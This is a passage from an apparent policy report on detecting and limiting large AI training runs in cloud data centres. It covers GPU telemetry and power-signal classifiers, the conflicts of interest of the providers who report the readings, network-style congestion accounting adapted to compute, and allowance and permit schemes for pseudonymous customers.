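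In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a much wider range of jobs, many of them disguised. They used nine counters that Nvidia's standard software can read without slowing the chip: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flow in each direction between the chip and the rest of the machine. They read each counter once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

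Their classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on each 30-second window of readings. It correctly classified 98.2% of windows from runs it had not learned from. It flagged 98.9% of the windows from training workloads (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on each of nine GPU models after leaving that model out of the data it learned from, and accuracy was 100% for eight of them.

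They then ran a contest in which one side disguised training as something else and the other retrained the classifier to detect it. The contest lasted five rounds and covered 20 families of disguise. New disguises often worked at first, but the classifier detected every one after it had learned from examples. The last round was the hardest test because the disguising side could examine the classifier itself. When the classifier had learned from that round's other disguises but not the one under test, it detected between 43% and 87% of the disguised training.

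The results on several GPUs matter more for limiting large-scale training, since no frontier model fits on a single chip. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that Rahman and Tajdari ran across the GPUs of one machine, even when the method of disguise was new to it. Chips that train together have to exchange data in a regular way, which gives the classifier more evidence. This is encouraging, but the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, and nobody has published a comparable test on thousands.

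### A rhythm in the power supply

In a large training run, power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) asks whether a meter on a whole data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm.

A training run's rhythm drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, so a single overheating GPU can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. In simulations, such a test caught 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% after moderate drift.

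To follow the drift, their detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then searches for the path across frames that stays on the strongest signal without jumping too far in frequency. Sonar operators use the same method to follow the sound of a moving vessel. In the simulation, inference has no steady rhythm, so no path through it scores well. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of windows, the detector caught at least 96% of training when the operator did not try to hide it.

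A basic meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, so the sampling rate in Rahman and Tajdari's study would be too low for this method.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise, and only one did much to defeat the detector. It made the rhythm extremely irregular, and in its strongest form it hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. But a real run lasts for weeks, and a single day of monitoring caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with about one false alarm per thousand runs.

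The disguise also makes training take more computation. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model on such irregular schedules, it needed between 93% and 267% more computation to become as good as a normally trained one. This helps a provider that also counts operations. If the same increase applied to a model that normally takes 10^25 FLOP to train, the disguised run would take between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the extra chip-hours would appear on the bill. But the test model had only 30 million parameters, and the increase may be different for a model thousands of times larger.

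All the power readings in the detection tests are simulated. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from a study of how AI loads affect electricity grids, and wrote the model of inference themselves. They had no readings from a real data centre to check either model against, so the true false-alarm rate is unknown. It could be well above 1%, because the method detects regular cycles whatever their cause. In another test, they simulated five loads that were not completed training, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and their classifiers labelled at least 97% of the traces as training. A customer running a model over a long list of documents might innocently produce a similar pattern.

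In a shared building, a meter on the main supply could at best show that someone is training a model. To link the training to a particular account, the provider would need separate power readings from the machines that account uses. It already takes such readings, though perhaps not twice a second.

### A hundred training jobs among 100,000

A detector's accuracy figures can be misleading when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose customers declare 100,000 jobs as inference, but 100 of them are really training, and the provider uses a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. The classifier flags about 99 of the 100 training jobs (98.9% recall). It also flags about 3,057 of the 99,900 actual inference jobs (a 3.06% false-alarm rate), so only about one flag in 32 is correct.

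Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of flags were correct. Both figures follow from the same error rates. They differ because 62% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data were training, which left few other runs for the classifier to flag by mistake, while only 0.1% of the jobs in the example are training.

The example simplifies by treating each job as a single window. A day-long job contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, an honest customer's job would set off about 88 flags. A sensible provider would act only when it flagged a large share of a job's windows. This would remove nearly all the false alarms if errors were independent from one window to the next, but they probably aren't, because a service that resembles training at one moment is likely to resemble it an hour later.

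In one comparison, the classifier made no errors on new runs without disguises. But the study had only 537 runs that were not training, and even a perfect score on all of them would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5%, which would mean misclassifying about 500 honest jobs in the example.

Most of these false alarms are easy to avoid, because most jobs are too small to matter. A job on eight H100s at 40% utilisation would take a century to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider can tell from the bill that such a job is small, and can ignore it whatever it looks like.

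Large jobs are rare in the published records. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs that a single project used to develop language models. Small jobs were the most common, but a few large ones used most of the GPU time. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) covers 3,079 training jobs on a much bigger cluster, each using at least 128 GPUs. Only about 110 of them (3.6%) used 5,000 or more.

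Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs are large enough to deserve attention. The table shows the result for different numbers of hidden training jobs among them, and for a disguise that cuts recall to 43%. The job counts are hypothetical.

| Jobs examined | Really training | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
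| The 1,000 largest | 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| The 1,000 largest | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| The 1,000 largest, with training disguised | 20 | 9 | 30 | 22% |

Without any change to the classifier, the filter reduces the wrong flags from about 3,000 to about 30, few enough for a person to look into each one. It also ignores any training job below the cut-off. This is harmless if the job is separate, but it can miss a large run that a customer has split among several accounts.

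The jobs that remain are also the hardest to judge. They include the inference services of popular chatbots, which run on thousands of chips, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for services of that size. The 3.06% in the table comes from machines with at most eight GPUs.

A flagged workload should prompt an inquiry. Heim and colleagues wanted customers to declare a large job's purpose as well as its compute, so that the provider could investigate when an automatic classification contradicts the declaration or is inconclusive. A pseudonymous customer can take part in most of this process. The provider can send questions to the account, and the customer might reply with evidence of user traffic that fits an inference service. Only a customer who could not explain a large job would need to choose between giving a name and losing access to the chips.

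### Who vouches for the meter

So far this section has considered only customers with something to hide. A provider may also want a low reading if it is an AI developer or has a stake in one. The provider controls the machine and the software that reads the counters, while a tenant usually controls only its own programs.

Heim and colleagues noted that some cloud providers train their own models, as Google does, or have ties to a developer, as Microsoft does to OpenAI and Amazon does to Anthropic. In such cases the provider and developer interests both profit from rapid progress, which gives them unusually strong reasons to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues recommended outside scrutiny and a scheme for whistleblowers, and suggested that providers might eventually need licences. They also wanted the rules to cover a company's use of its own chips, so that nobody could avoid them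 by calling the work internal.

The provider's logs are the only complete source available today, but the provider could alter them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use, and put billing and similar records among those that regulators could rely on now.

An auditor could check the provider's usage records against other facts. If a building holds 50,000 accelerators, the accelerator-hours in use and idle should add up to 50,000 times the number of hours in the period. An independent customer also has its own record of what it rented. There is no second record for the provider's own training runs, where an auditor most needs one.

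Attested hardware would keep the provider from controlling the readings. In attestation, a chip signs a statement with a built-in secret key, so that a distant party can check where the statement came from and whether anyone has changed it. Rahman and Tajdari listed what their method would need for a regulator to trust it even if the owner of the machines tried to cheat. The owner must be unable to tamper with the counters as the monitor reads them. The chip must sign each reading so that nobody can substitute an old one. And the regulator must be able to verify that the monitoring program is the approved version, since the owner could otherwise install one that labels every workload as inference.

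None of this is ready. In their study of hidden computation, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant counter readings and attested monitoring software do not yet exist. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considered such counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed them to find faults. He cited an estimate that proper on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

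An inspector can measure power with their own meter, without relying on the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five seconds of data, they could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models not used to train their classifier. They also disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during the weight update raised the last figure to at least 98%.

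*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of training. The inspector records the chip's current while it does its declared work, then flags any later current that looks different. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including disguised ones. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

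Rare events cause trouble here too. At that rate, 10,000 probes on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An inspector could instead look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run would set off thousands together, but nobody has tried this yet.

The method also depends on the original recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal. It then misses hidden training without raising the false alarms on honest work that might reveal the problem. The inspector can test the monitor with known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure. Recording the permitted work in advance is more practical for a provider's own chatbot service than for a public cloud, where customers run thousands of different programs.

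Probes of this kind need physical access to the machines. Gargiulo and Kulp expected that a regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. A meter on the whole building's power supply is much easier to install but gives less information. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which an electricity company would certainly notice. But hundreds of data centres and many cryptocurrency mines and factories draw as much. The meter could contradict a provider's claim that 10,000 chips were idle, but it wouldn't show what they were doing.

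| Source of readings | What it can show | Who could falsify it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Chips, hours, power and traffic for each account | The provider | In use |
| Attested chip counters | Activity of each chip, with the chip's signature | Someone who can break into the chip or extract its key | Years away |
| Outside power meter | Type of work, and a rough limit on the amount | Someone who can reach the meter or spoil its reference recording | Tested on single GPUs and in simulation |

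Pseudonymous accounts make the conflict of interest harder to police. A provider could run its own training under several invented labels, which would look like ordinary customers in its logs. KYC records would make this riskier because the provider would also have to invent companies. Without those records, an auditor could compare the accounts with payments from outside, since a provider's own project brings in no new money. A regulator could also put outside meters on the largest clusters, regardless of the listed renter. This would require no customer names and would cover the provider's own work too.

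## Congestion accounting, and how far it carries over to compute

A provider can use its meters to estimate how much a customer computed and what kind of work it was. Internet engineers once had a similar problem with heavy users of shared networks, and some proposed measuring how much each user's traffic adds to congestion for everyone else. A network can use this measure to limit a customer it knows only as a connection, without inspecting what the customer sends, so it is an attractive model for limiting how much compute a pseudonymous customer uses.

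### Bytes, flows and the wrong users

Computers send data over the Internet in blocks called packets, usually of up to about 1,500 bytes. Packets from many users share the same links. Congestion occurs when packets arrive at a link faster than it can carry them. They wait in a queue, and if the queue gets too long, the equipment drops some of them.

A small number of heavy users can cause much of the congestion on a network. *Congestion Exposure (ConEx) Concepts and Use Cases* (Briscoe, Woundy and Cooper, 2012) compares the ways network companies have tried to restrain them. It is an introduction published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. A common method is a volume cap, such as 10 gigabytes a month. But a cap counts a byte sent at four in the morning the same as one sent at the busiest time of the evening, so someone who backs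 up a computer overnight can use up a month's allowance without slowing anybody down. A speed limit has a similar fault, because it holds users back when the link is empty and may not hold them back enough when it is full.

The Internet also has a built-in way of sharing links. Most traffic follows the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which makes a sender slow down when its packets go missing. When several connections, or flows, compete for one link under similar conditions, each gets roughly the same speed. A program that opens ten flows therefore gets about ten times as much of the link as a program that opens one. Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, argued that a fair system would look at the burden each user places on others instead of equalizing speed across flows.

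Dividing a link equally between users instead of flows stops this trick, but it ignores how often each user is active. Suppose 100 customers of a data centre share a link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and each uses it 1% of the time. A customer who needs the link will usually find it free. If six customers start using it half the time, the other 94 will typically share it with three heavy users and get 250 megabits per second, a quarter of the speed they had before, even though the link is always divided equally.

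Some companies tried to identify the application behind each traffic flow and slow down the flows they thought least valuable. Developers responded by disguising their traffic, much as a customer might disguise a training run to get past a workload classifier. Measuring congestion avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the traffic is for.

### Congestion-volume

The proposed measure is congestion-volume, the number of a user's bytes that the network drops or marks as congested in a given period. Briscoe and colleagues define congestion as the probability that a packet will be dropped or marked. Congestion-volume is therefore the amount of data sent multiplied by the congestion on its path.

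In their example, Alice sends 1 gigabyte while the network is dropping 0.2% of packets, which gives her a congestion-volume of 2 megabytes. She then sends another 3 gigabytes while the network is dropping 0.1%, which adds 3 megabytes, for a total of 5. The second transfer was three times as large as the first but added only 1.5 times as much congestion-volume. If the network had been dropping no packets when she sent the 4 gigabytes, her congestion-volume would have been zero.

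In practice, counting the bytes in dropped or marked packets gives the result of this multiplication directly, because the network drops or marks packets more often as congestion gets worse.

The measure comes from economics. Once a link exists, its owner pays almost nothing to carry one more packet. Briscoe argued in his doctoral dissertation, *Re-feedback* (2009), that the marginal cost of using a network is entirely the congestion caused by the extra use. Other users bear that cost through longer waits or lost packets.

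Briscoe built on work by the mathematician Frank Kelly, who published a model with colleagues in 1998 of how a price could make users take this cost into account. Suppose the network charges a price *p* per unit of traffic, which rises with congestion along the route. A user who sends at speed *x* gets a benefit of *w* ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *w* is the amount the user is willing to pay per second. With a logarithm, every doubling of speed is worth the same to the user, whether from slow to moderate or from fast to very fast. The user does best at the speed where a little more would cost exactly what it is worth:

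*w* / *x* = *p*, so *x* = *w* / *p*.

If congestion doubles the price, the user halves their speed and still pays *w* per second. Kelly and colleagues proved that when all users do this, their total benefit is as large as the network can provide.

Briscoe accepted that most people dislike bills that change from minute to minute. A network can instead charge a fixed fee for an allowance that lets the user cause a certain amount of congestion each month. *Flow Rate Fairness* stresses that a contractual limit like this is not congestion pricing, since the customer's bill stays the same.

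### Congestion Exposure, step by step

To charge congestion to an allowance, a network has to know how much of it each user causes, including on links that belong to other companies. Congestion Exposure (ConEx) was designed to provide this information. Mathis and Briscoe (2015), in *Congestion Exposure (ConEx) Concepts, Abstract Mechanism, and Requirements*, describe how it works:

1. As a queue grows, the equipment at that link marks a rising share of the packets passing through, or drops them. The marks belong to an older system called Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN).
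2. The receiving computer reports the marks and losses to the sender, which is supposed to slow down.
3. The sender declares this congestion in the headers of the packets it sends next. If it has lost a packet of 1,500 bytes, it has to put a declaration on at least 1,500 bytes of later traffic.
4. A policer at the point where the user's traffic enters the network counts the declared bytes and charges them to the user's allowance.
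5. An auditor further along the route checks that the sender has declared at least as much congestion as its packets actually met.

The first two steps were already part of the Internet. The third is needed because the policer is at the entrance to the network, while most of the congestion happens further on. The receiver's reports travel back past the entrance, but the two computers can encrypt them, so the sender has to repeat the information where the network can read it.

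Equipment in the middle of a route can also estimate how much congestion lies ahead. If a stream of packets carries declarations on 0.3% of its bytes and has collected congestion marks on 0.1%, it will probably collect marks on another 0.2% before it arrives.

The policer uses a token bucket, a counter that fills at a steady rate up to a maximum. The user's contract sets the rate. Each declared packet removes tokens equal to its size in bytes, and other packets remove none. Users who send enormous amounts of data over uncongested links therefore keep a full bucket. If the bucket runs low, the policer starts dropping some of the user's packets, declared or not.

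Experiments showed that two buckets per user work better than one. *Network Performance Isolation using Congestion Policing* (Briscoe, 2014) describes a deep bucket that takes minutes or hours to fill and limits the user's long-term average. A second bucket holds only two or three packets' worth of tokens but fills about ten times as fast. It stops a user from saving up tokens for hours and then causing heavy congestion all at once.

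Once declarations use up an allowance, senders have a reason to declare too little. The auditor works best near the receiver, where packets have already collected nearly all their marks. If a sender has under-declared, the auditor can delay or drop enough of its traffic to remove any advantage. A sender may not yet know how much congestion a new connection will cause, so it can make some declarations, called credit, in advance.

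A cheating sender might abandon a flow when the auditor catches it and start another under a new label, which Mathis and Briscoe call identity whitewashing. In their design, the auditor opens a separate record for a flow only after receiving a declared packet from it, and declared packets use up the sender's allowance. The auditor treats all flows without declarations as one misbehaving group. A sender therefore has to use some of its allowance to have a new label treated separately, whereas a customer can usually open a new cloud account without giving anything up.

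An earlier design by Briscoe and colleagues, re-ECN, followed the same principle but only worked if the receiver supported ECN. ConEx lets a sender declare lost packets and marked packets separately, so the sender can use it with receivers that don't support ECN.

### A contract without a name

The policer has to debit the right bucket, but it can do so without identifying the user. Briscoe and colleagues define a user as the party to a contract with the network, whether a person, a household, a company or another network. The contract need not involve payment. Students on a university network, for example, count as users if they have agreed to its rules.

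In his dissertation, Briscoe explained why the contract is enough. The network charges congestion to whoever hands it the packet, and on a wired connection it can tell who that is by the wire the packet came in on. A false sender address on the packet doesn't affect the charge. When the packet moves on to a second network, that network can charge the first, and so on along the route. Each party only needs to recognise its immediate neighbour, so nobody needs an identity valid across the whole Internet.

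A chain of cloud resellers could work in the same way. The data centre would charge a reseller for the load that the reseller's customers impose, and leave the reseller to recover the charge from them. The American rule on remote access to chips takes the opposite approach, since it may require a data centre to find out who its customers' customers are.

This anonymity has two limits. The auditor must be able to distinguish flows, and Briscoe reported that he could not find a design that avoids this. The network also relies on each contract being hard to duplicate. A household usually has one line, and installing another takes time and money, whereas a cloud customer can open several accounts in an afternoon and hold an allowance in each.

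### How far it got

ConEx seems never to have gone beyond specifications and experiments. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the 2012 and 2015 documents for information, not as standards, and neither reports a commercial network using it. Engineers also specified an experimental format for ConEx in IPv6, the newer Internet addressing system.

Briscoe and colleagues anticipated the main obstacle, which was that networks can't reward senders for declaring congestion until some senders do so, and senders have little reason to start without a reward. They hoped that developers of "scavenger" software, which sends large files only when there is spare capacity, would go first, because a volume cap penalises their users and a congestion allowance would not.

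Some engineers disagreed that congestion was the right thing to measure, and defended rough equality between flows as a reasonable aim for ordinary traffic. *Slowdown as a metric for congestion control fairness*, a later paper, still describes equal flow rates as the conventional definition of fairness, and proposes another alternative based on how much one flow delays another. In *Thoughts on cost fairness metric* (2023), an exchange on an Internet engineering mailing list, Briscoe still defended the rate of congestion as a good measure, but agreed that it is fair only if network equipment marks packets fairly, and that engineers would have to agree on how to do that. A fair signal matters more for compute, where the company that produces it may also be competing with its customers.

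### Five tenants on one link

A cloud data centre avoids the stand-off between senders and networks because one company controls both the links and the software that runs every customer's virtual machines. *Network Performance Isolation in Data Centres using Congestion Exposure (ConEx)* (Briscoe and Sridharan, 2012) proposes putting a policer in that software on each server. If a customer's operating system doesn't support ConEx, the provider can collect the congestion reports itself.

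Their main example uses a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) and assumes that each flow adjusts its speed in inverse proportion to congestion, as the users in Kelly's model do. A single flow runs at the full 1 Gb/s, and the link marks 0.002% of its bits, which amounts to 20 kilobits per second (kb/s) of congestion. When a second flow joins, each runs at 500 megabits per second (Mb/s) and the marking rate doubles to 0.004%, so each flow still causes 20 kb/s of congestion.

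Now suppose five customers, called tenants, share the link. Each has an allowance of 40 kb/s, enough for two flows, but together they try to run 15. Without policers, every flow would get a fifteenth of the link. The policers limit each tenant to two flows' worth of congestion.

| Tenant | Flows | Speed without a policer | Speed with a policer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 333 Mb/s | 200 Mb/s |
| B | 3 | 200 Mb/s | 200 Mb/s |
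| C | 3 | 200 Mb/s | 200 Mb/s |
| D | 2 | 133 Mb/s | 200 Mb/s |
| E | 2 | 133 Mb/s | 200 Mb/s |

The figures with a policer come from the example, and those without follow from dividing the link by 15. With the policers at work, the link marks 0.02% of all bits. Each tenant therefore causes 200 Mb/s × 0.02% = 40 kb/s of congestion, exactly its allowance, and the five together cause 200 kb/s. Tenant A gains nothing by opening extra flows. (The 2012 draft misprints a few of its numbers, and Briscoe corrected them when he repeated the example in 2014.)

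If all tenants sent data constantly, a simpler rule that gave each a fifth of the link would do just as well. Counting congestion works better when tenants send intermittently. In another of the draft's examples, three tenants send files of different sizes, and at first each sends 80 Mb/s on average. The link is mostly empty, and each causes an average of 2 kb/s of congestion. Later, all three send more. The tenant with medium-sized files now sends five times as much but causes about eight times as much congestion, because its transfers take longer on a busy link and overlap more with other tenants' transfers. A limit of 16 kb/s on its average congestion would allow this but nothing more. If it tried to send more, its policer would drop the excess, and the other two tenants would not lose any further speed.

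A tenant can also reduce its congestion without sending less. Suppose a tenant sending a very large file changes its software to give way to other traffic, which cuts the congestion it causes from 20 kb/s to 2.2 kb/s. Whenever a competing tenant sends a short file, that file now gets 90% of the link instead of half, and finishes in five-ninths of the time. The link is then free again, and the large file catches up. According to Briscoe and Sridharan, the large file should finish hardly any later than before, while using about a ninth as much of its owner's allowance.

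Briscoe and Sridharan admitted that this seems too good to be true. Their model leaves out the start of each transfer, when the sender is finding out how fast it can send. In experiments, the *Slowdown* paper found that this phase takes up most of a short flow's duration and that, contrary to theory, giving short flows priority did not beat equal sharing. The gains from giving way may therefore be smaller than Briscoe and Sridharan expected, but the policer could still hold a tenant to its allowance.

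*Network Performance Isolation in Data Centres using Congestion Policing* (Briscoe and Sridharan, 2014), a revised draft, deals with tenants whose machines are spread over many servers. The policers on all those servers draw on a single allowance of tokens, which a tenant can move to whichever machine needs them most. Tenants might also transfer tokens to each other. The draft expired in August 2014 with its security section still unwritten.

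### The same scheme for accelerators

Nobody seems to have published a version of this scheme for accelerators, so the design and tests below are inferences from the network version.

It first needs a signal of congestion. A provider's software assigns chips to jobs, and when too few are free, some requests have to wait. Let *q* be the share of the chips requested at a given moment that the provider can't supply. If customers ask for 50,000 chips and the provider has 40,000, then 10,000 are lacking and *q* is 20%. If the provider has chips to spare, *q* is zero. The counterpart of congestion-volume would be

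congested chip-hours = chips used × hours × *q*.

A customer who uses 100 chips for ten hours while *q* is 20% would accrue 200 congested chip-hours, but might accrue none for the same work on a quiet Sunday.

Pre-emption could also serve as a congestion signal. Some providers rent out spare chips cheaply on condition that they can take them back when another customer needs them. Taking back a chip resembles dropping a packet, but counting pre-emptions would not show how much each customer contributed to congestion. Network equipment drops or marks packets more or less at random, so a user who sends twice as many packets has about twice as many dropped or marked. A cloud provider takes chips back from the customers with the cheapest contracts, who may have done very little to cause the shortage.

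A third possibility is the spot price, the changing price at which some providers sell spare capacity. It is closest to Kelly's idea, and customers can see it for themselves. But a provider may raise the price to increase its profits, or keep it steady to avoid annoying customers. The price would then be a poor measure of how much one customer is delaying another.

Declarations matter less for cloud compute than for networks. A network needs them because its policer can't observe congestion further along the route, whereas a cloud provider can read its own queue. They might still help, though. A customer could declare how many chips a job will need and for how long, as a sender does with credit, so that the provider can check the allowance before the job starts. A reseller could also declare to the data centre the load from its customers.

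The policer would again be a token bucket, filled with congested chip-hours and attached to an account instead of a wire, but it would have to act differently when the bucket runs out. A network can drop one packet in a hundred and the sender slows down a little. A large training run needs all its chips at once, so removing a few may stop the whole job until the developer restarts it on fewer. Briscoe's dissertation discusses a similar difference between uses of a network. A file transfer still works at half speed, but some applications become useless below a certain speed, and for those it can be better to refuse entry than to slow everyone down. For training runs, the provider would probably have to make most of its decisions at the start.

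An audit would compare the job's declared size and length with the provider's billing records and telemetry. It would also have to check the provider, because the provider produces both the congestion signal and the bill. A provider that trains its own models could record an empty queue whenever one of its runs is using the chips. Customers could also distort the signal by requesting chips they don't want, so that a rival's work uses up more of its allowance. A deposit on each request would discourage this.

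### An idle cluster and a busy one

Like ConEx, the design is attractive for pseudonymous customers because it needs an account and a counter but doesn't involve looking at anyone's code. Two simple cases are enough to test whether it would limit large-scale AI training.

In the first, a developer rents 32,500 H100s for ninety days and runs them at 40% utilisation, which is enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. The provider has 40,000 chips, and its other customers never want more than 7,000 of them at once. Nobody has to wait, so *q* is zero throughout and the policer takes no tokens from the developer's allowance, even though the run is large enough to reach the thresholds in the California and New York laws.

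In the second case, students at a university submit 3,000 small jobs in the week before a deadline. Each job uses eight chips for four hours, and all of them run at the busiest time of day, when a fifth of the demand goes unmet. The jobs use 96,000 chip-hours in total, and the university is charged for 19,200 congested chip-hours. At the same utilisation, they perform about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/700 of the training run's total. The jobs are also separate pieces of work, and none exceeds 5 × 10^19 operations.

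The table adds a third case, in which the developer does the same training run on a cluster where a fifth of demand goes unmet for all ninety days.

| Case | Chip-hours | Operations | Congested chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large run, nobody waiting | 70.2 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0 |
| Same run, a fifth of demand unmet | 70.2 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 14 million |
| 3,000 student jobs, a fifth of demand unmet | 96,000 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 19,200 |

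The two training runs produce the same model. Congestion accounting assigns zero congested chip-hours to one and 14 million to the other, only because demand from other customers differed when they ran.

*ConEx Concepts and Use Cases* (Moncaster, Leslie and colleagues, 2011), an early draft of the 2012 introduction, explained that congestion comes from sharing capacity with others and not simply from using it. Without congestion, there is no need to restrict how much anyone sends. This is sensible for a network, since the policer is only meant to prevent harm to other users. But a government that wants to limit frontier training is worried about what the finished model can do, which doesn't depend on whether other customers were waiting for the same capacity.

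The first case may be unrealistic, because advanced accelerators have been scarce and a customer who takes 81% of a cluster will normally make somebody wait. A provider could also count the customers it turned away when it accepted the booking, so that a reservation made months ahead would still use up allowance. Many large runs would therefore use up some allowance. But a developer could still choose a provider with spare capacity, or pay for a new data centre that nobody else has asked to use. Congestion accounting is designed to encourage such choices, because they move heavy work to where it delays nobody else.

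The limit would also weaken as providers install more chips, because queues would get shorter and each chip-hour would use up less of an allowance. The extra capacity would make larger training runs possible, so the policer would tend to restrict developers least when they could train the largest models.

Congested chip-hours therefore measure how much a customer delays other customers. A provider might want this measure to allocate scarce chips, and a university could use it to persuade researchers to run long jobs at night, but it is a very poor measure of the size of a training run.

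### Weighting by the size of the cluster

The provider might fix this by charging more for chips that work together, since only a large connected cluster can train a frontier model quickly. It would multiply each customer's congested chip-hours by a weight that grows with the number of connected chips.

This fails on the idle cluster, where *q* is zero and multiplying it by a weight still gives zero. The weight has to apply to ordinary chip-hours instead. Suppose the weight is the number of connected chips divided by 10,000. The charge for the training run is then 70.2 million × 3.25, or about 228 million units. The charge for the student jobs, which use eight chips each, is 96,000 × 0.0008, or about 77 units. The training run's charge is now roughly three million times that of the student jobs, and neither charge depends on how busy the cluster is.

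The weighted charge distinguishes the two cases, but it no longer depends on congestion. It measures compute and adds a penalty for size. Adding a congestion charge would only bring back the problem that identical training runs are charged different amounts.

The penalty for size also favours customers who train slowly. A developer with 750 H100s needs 400 days to perform about 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, and would be charged 540,000 units. One with 33,000 H100s would perform slightly fewer operations in a week but be charged 18.3 million units, about 34 times as much. A regulator might accept this if it cares mostly about how fast someone can train a large model. But the penalty would be a poor way to enforce a threshold on total operations, like the one in the EU's AI Act.

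More seriously, the weight gives customers a reason to divide their work. Congestion-volume is additive, so a sender that splits its traffic between two flows causes the same total congestion at the same level of marking. But with a weight that grows with size, if the developer with 32,500 chips can make them look like two separate clusters of 16,250, its total charge falls by half, and with ten clusters it falls by nine-tenths. To prevent this, the provider would have to link the clusters through its network readings, which the developer could disguise, though this would slow its work somewhat.

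A count of chip-hours or operations adds up like congestion-volume, and it doesn't depend on other customers' activity. The rest of the network design would work with such a count. A provider could give each account a token bucket, fill it at a contracted rate, and let all the customer's machines draw on it through one shared policer, as Briscoe and Sridharan proposed. A second, shallower bucket could limit how fast the customer uses a large allowance. None of this requires the customer's name, but the shared policer can only combine the use of machines that the provider knows belong to the same customer.

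## Allowances, and the customer with many accounts

Once a provider can count each account's chip-hours or operations, it has to decide how much each account may use. It could set this allowance in several ways, but under most of them a customer who opens a second account gets a second allowance.

### Five forms of allowance

The simplest allowance is a cap on the number of chips an account can hold at one time. A cap of 750 H100s would prevent one account from completing a frontier training run within ninety days, but it wouldn't limit what a patient customer does over several years.

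A token bucket limits use over time and still allows short bursts. If the bucket holds at most *D* tokens and gains *r* tokens a day, then after *t* days in which the account uses *u* tokens,

new balance = min(*D*, old balance + *r* × *t*) − *u*.

The policer acts when the balance would fall below zero. Over any *t* days, the account can use at most *D* + *r* × *t*. For example, a bucket that holds 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP (*D*) and gains 2 × 10^22 a day (*r*) allows at most 10^25 FLOP in a year. At 40% utilisation, 32,500 H100s would empty a full bucket in two and a half days, and 758 would take fifteen months. Over two years the bucket allows up to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so it can't enforce a fixed limit on total use.

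A lifetime ledger can limit an account's total compute because it counts everything the account has ever used, and the allowance never refills. But it eventually shuts out honest customers too. A university running a thousand unrelated projects on 750 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 400 days and could never use the account again, even though none of its models came near the EU's threshold.

A uniform price, a fee or tax on every unit of compute, discourages large-scale use without forbidding any of it. With tradable permits, a regulator caps the total compute that all customers can use, issues permits for that amount and lets the holders trade them. One rich developer could still buy most of the permits.

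### Proposals for compute permits

Two proposals for tradable permits appeared in early 2026, and neither deals with pseudonymous customers. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggested that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and those with strong safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Random audits and rising penalties would make evasion more expensive than compliance. Christoph listed splitting workloads to stay below thresholds among the unsolved design problems.

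The risk weighting also creates a way to cheat. If one developer needs 0.8 permits per unit and another needs 1.5, the second can save almost half its permits by running its work through the first one's account. To detect this, a regulator would have to know whose work it was.

The other proposal covers inference rather than training. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, wanted to make AI more efficient and give smaller companies a new source of income. A governing body would give free annual allowances of power to companies that use more than a set number of FLOP. Each company's allowance would be

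allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor,

where output is the company's FLOP, the benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs per FLOP, and the assistance factor lets the regulator favour or penalise a company. Companies could sell what they don't use or save it for later years.

This only weakly limits the amount of computation. A company that is exactly as efficient as the benchmark and has an assistance factor of 1 receives enough power to repeat all the operations counted as its output. A more efficient company can perform more. The scheme mainly limits wasted electricity, as Bornstein and Bedi intended.

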